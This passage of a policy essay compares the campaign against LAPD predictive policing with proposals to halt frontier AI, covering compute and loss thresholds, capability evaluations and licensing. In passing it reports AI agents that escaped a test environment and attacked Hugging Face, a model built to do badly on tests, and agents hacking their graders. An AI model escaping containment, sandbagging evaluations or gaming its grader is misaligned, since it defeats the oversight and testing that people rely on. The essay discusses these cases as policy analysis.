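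Calls to stop AI can strengthen it too. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that people who warned about superintelligence helped create the companies they now fear. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

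Landau-Taylor also says that outsiders took over the name "AI safety", and that the original group then switched to "AI alignment" and lost that name too. This resembles co-optation as the coalition describes it. But the coalition never persuaded the LAPD that predictive policing was powerful, whereas investors who hear warnings that AI could take over the world also learn how powerful it might be. The history is good evidence that the warnings inspired particular founders, but weaker evidence that they sped up AI overall, since other people might have founded similar companies later.

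### What happens without the tool

When police give up a forecast, officers still have to decide where to go, and their own judgment may be no better. This is less of a problem for a halt to frontier AI, because people could keep using the models they already have. Hospitals, for example, would not lose any model they depend on. But people would miss out on whatever better models could have done, such as finding cures sooner.

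A halt to AI training faces a problem that Santa Cruz's ban on predictive policing did not. Santa Cruz residents were no worse off if another city kept using PredPol, but if one country stops training frontier models and another continues, the resulting models affect people in both.

Chesterman warns that prohibition seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or abroad. He thinks some red lines have worked, including those against human cloning and biological and chemical weapons. But he doubts a law can easily define how closely a machine may resemble a human mind.

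Landau-Taylor expects a different replacement for private AI development. He thinks that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is too dangerous for private companies, the government will develop it for military purposes, probably with many of the same researchers. This would be another case of something abolished returning in a different form, as Mathiesen warned. So far this has not happened, since the accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 left development with the companies. A treaty that also bound governments would address the problem if other countries could check that armies were complying.

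He also asks what a delay would achieve. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so the government might handle superintelligence less well in 2032 than in 2027. Supporters of a halt can answer that alignment researchers would have five more years to work, even if politicians learned nothing.

### Who asks for the stop and who bears the harm

The coalition built its campaign in Skid Row, among people the police were watching, whereas many of the best-known calls to slow or stop AI come from scientists, executives and employees of the companies that build it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company's chief executive was calling for a slower pace at the time. A rough equivalent in policing would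 be Chief Moore asking the commission to limit his own patrols.

There is good reason to be suspicious of this, because a company that helps design a limit can choose one that suits it, a danger the coalition would recognize at once. But the people inside AI companies also bear the risk they describe, while the officers who ran LASER were very unlikely to end up on its list. If a future AI system could kill everyone, no group has a special claim to speak for those at risk, and a warning isn't false just because it comes from an executive.

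For the harms AI does today, the coalition's approach carries over well. Prospect describes a system, studied by the journalist and academic Virginia Eubanks, that matched unhoused people in Los Angeles with housing. The system encouraged them to document their dependence on illegal drugs, because this made them more eligible for a subsidized home, but police could easily get the same information. It also counted jail as "secure housing". The people the system affected had a far better claim than its designers to decide its future.

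Halting frontier AI would not have stopped that system, which needed nothing like a frontier model. A Skid Row resident could therefore support all of the coalition's demands and still see little benefit in a halt.

### Evidence from use and evidence from forecasts

The department ran LASER for more than seven years before it ended, so the coalition and the auditors could point to names on a list, missing scores and parked cars that counted as patrols. Nobody can audit superintelligence before it exists, so people who want to stop it have to rely on incidents with weaker systems, laboratory tests and expert opinion.

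Experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2023 survey in which 38 percent of computer scientists put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. About two thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though all the respondents were making forecasts about technology they had never seen.

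LASER also acted on forecasts, and abolitionists objected to that. Someone could consistently reject LASER and support stopping a company from training a model because of what the model might do, since the two forecasts have very different consequences for the people they restrict. A man on LASER's list could be stopped and searched on his way home, while a company that can't train its next model loses money.

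The stronger reason to act on forecasts about AI is that some failures would be permanent. A city can try PredPol for a year, measure the results and drop it, but nobody could review an AI failure that killed everyone. However, people could use this reasoning to justify almost any restriction on almost any technology. Landau-Taylor accepts that the arguments for danger justify research, but finds them far too uncertain to justify a ban that might last for centuries and need worldwide surveillance.

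Some of the forecasts are less speculative than others. The Hugging Face attack is real-world evidence that agents can escape a test environment, and developers can test whether newer agents still do. It is much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable system would try to take over.

### What counts as having stopped

The LAPD stopped using PredPol but kept sending officers to places with a lot of past crime. A ban on frontier AI could fail in the same way if it prohibits only one method and developers reach the same result with another.

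The most common proposal is a limit on the computation used in training. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published new data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion of the news, that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

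A law that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute would therefore not have covered most of Anthropic's models that year. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has supported a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would have been less likely to miss these models, because it prohibits training above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of 10²⁶. But that limit would become less effective as training methods improved. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years if efficiency tripled every year, or in two years if it increased tenfold every year.

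backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. Nesov pointed out that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10²⁶, and guessed that matching one of those would still take about 10²⁶ even with the newest methods. A third commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than expected, so a pause couldn't last as long. All three were estimating from one company's brief statement.

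A falling limit would also need increasing enforcement. Landau-Taylor expects that officials would eventually seize computers that were once legal. The draft treaty's restrictions on research would slow this down, but only if inspectors could enforce them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Lower loss is better. Under his plan, companies would agree on loss limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that later stages of training can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures for four OpenAI models, along with scores from an index Anthropic uses to measure capability.

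| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. It might also have pushed companies to rely more on the later stages, which Kaplan thinks could make models less safe. Something similar happened when the LAPD replaced PredPol's formula with heat maps.

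Kaplan would instead measure what finished models can do, including whether they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, and have outside evaluators check the results. This comes closer to limiting the practice than limiting one technique would. It is also easier to dispute, because a developer could design a model to do badly on the chosen tests.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit how companies divide their computing power. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses for making models more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent, while 51 percent goes to serving customers. They admit that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat. They think stricter audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. The figures would be accurate only if the logs behind them were, as with the LAPD's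 records of time in PredPol's squares.

### Where the AI positions fall on the grid

The grid used earlier for policing separates ending a tool from ending the institution behind it. For frontier AI, the tool is the AI itself, and the institution is the companies that build it, along with the competition and pursuit of profit that drive them.

| | Change the institution | Keep the institution |
|---|---|---|
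| **Stop frontier AI** | Dan McQuillan comes closest | *Statement on Superintelligence*; Scher and colleagues; the advocacy groups' lawsuit |
| **Keep developing it** | Yoshua Bengio; O'Neill and colleagues | Dario Amodei; Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

Most people who want to stop frontier AI take Santa Cruz's position, not the coalition's. They would prohibit a technology, usually until someone proves it safe, and let the companies keep selling what they already have. Almost no one takes the coalition's position on frontier AI. McQuillan, who proposes people's councils, comes closest, but he objects to the AI that already exists.

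O'Neill and colleagues blame the institution. They argue that an AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth will probably learn to pursue growth, even if that harms people and the environment. They want to cap the use of resources, treat AI as a commons that people own and govern together, and favor tools that help people over agents that act on their own. This is a good argument about which systems companies choose to build, but it explains less about why training fails, since a publicly owned laboratory could also train an agent that tries to hack its grader.

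Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit this classification well, because they reject the idea that superintelligence should drive policy at all. Landau-Taylor doesn't fit well either, preferring to improve governments, universities and companies in general rather than slow AI down.

The largest difference from the policing debate is what would satisfy each side. The coalition would still have opposed PredPol if it had been proven accurate and fair, whereas proof that superintelligence was safe would remove most of the case for the three proposals in the top right corner, although the *Statement on Superintelligence* would still require public support. People who want to stop AI and people who want to align it mostly disagree about timing and trust, so they can work together, which the coalition and PredPol's developers could not.

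### Five AI measures under the non-reformist test

Critical Resistance's four questions can still help sort AI measures if "police" becomes "AI companies".

| Measure | Less money for the companies? | Challenges the belief that AI must advance? | Takes away tools? | Less frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Probably | Yes, if it is meant to last | Yes | Until methods catch up |
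| Licensing | No | No | Only if regulators refuse licenses | Only if regulators refuse licenses |
| Liability | If courts award damages | No | No | Perhaps |
| Pre-release testing | No | Depends on who uses the results | Not by itself | Only if a failed test blocks release |
| Interpretability research | No | Depends on the findings | No | No |

A compute cap does best on these questions. It does worse on Akbar's definition, which also requires that a measure strengthen the people fighting for it. Experts drafted the best-known versions of a cap, and inspectors would enforce them. A cap won by a mass movement would meet this definition more easily than the same cap agreed between governments. Gorz similarly thought it mattered how workers won a raise.

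Licensing is the measure most open to the coalition's objection that reform strengthens the institution. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, says Anthropic wrote a safety bill that treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier models. He thinks the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He also says the costs could give better-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

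McCandlish partly answered this in a December statement. IT之家 reports that he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient, so more of its models would fall outside the rules under a higher threshold. Both men could be right, since a rule can cover more of Anthropic's models and still be harder for a small company to afford. A useful test would be whether the regulator ever refuses a large company a license, just as police oversight laws can be tested by whether the overseer ever refuses a police request.

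Liability makes companies pay for harm. Chesterman wants strict duties of oversight and proof that a developer can pay for the damage it might do. He opposes treating AI systems as legal persons, because a company could then shift blame to a system that owns nothing. Liability can help injured people organize, since a lawsuit gives them a reason to meet and a way to obtain documents, as the coalition's records case did. But it does little to address extinction, because no one would survive to sue.

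Pre-release testing resembles the 2019 audit. A company can use a good result to justify a release, and opponents can use a bad one to demand a halt. Testing at that stage also comes too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped from a test environment. Tests would have to begin during training, in conditions secure enough to contain a failure.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior by studying its internal calculations. It is reformist in Gorz's sense, because it helps companies build better models and takes nothing away from them. Cappelen and colleagues class it with the optimistic approaches, so by their argument it could help the climber get higher. Yet the conditional halts depend on this kind of research, because nobody could show that a model was safe enough to lift the ban without some way to understand it. It might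 also reveal that a company had trained its model to hide something. The coalition got its best evidence against LASER from the police department's own files, and the nearest equivalent for an AI system may be inside the model.
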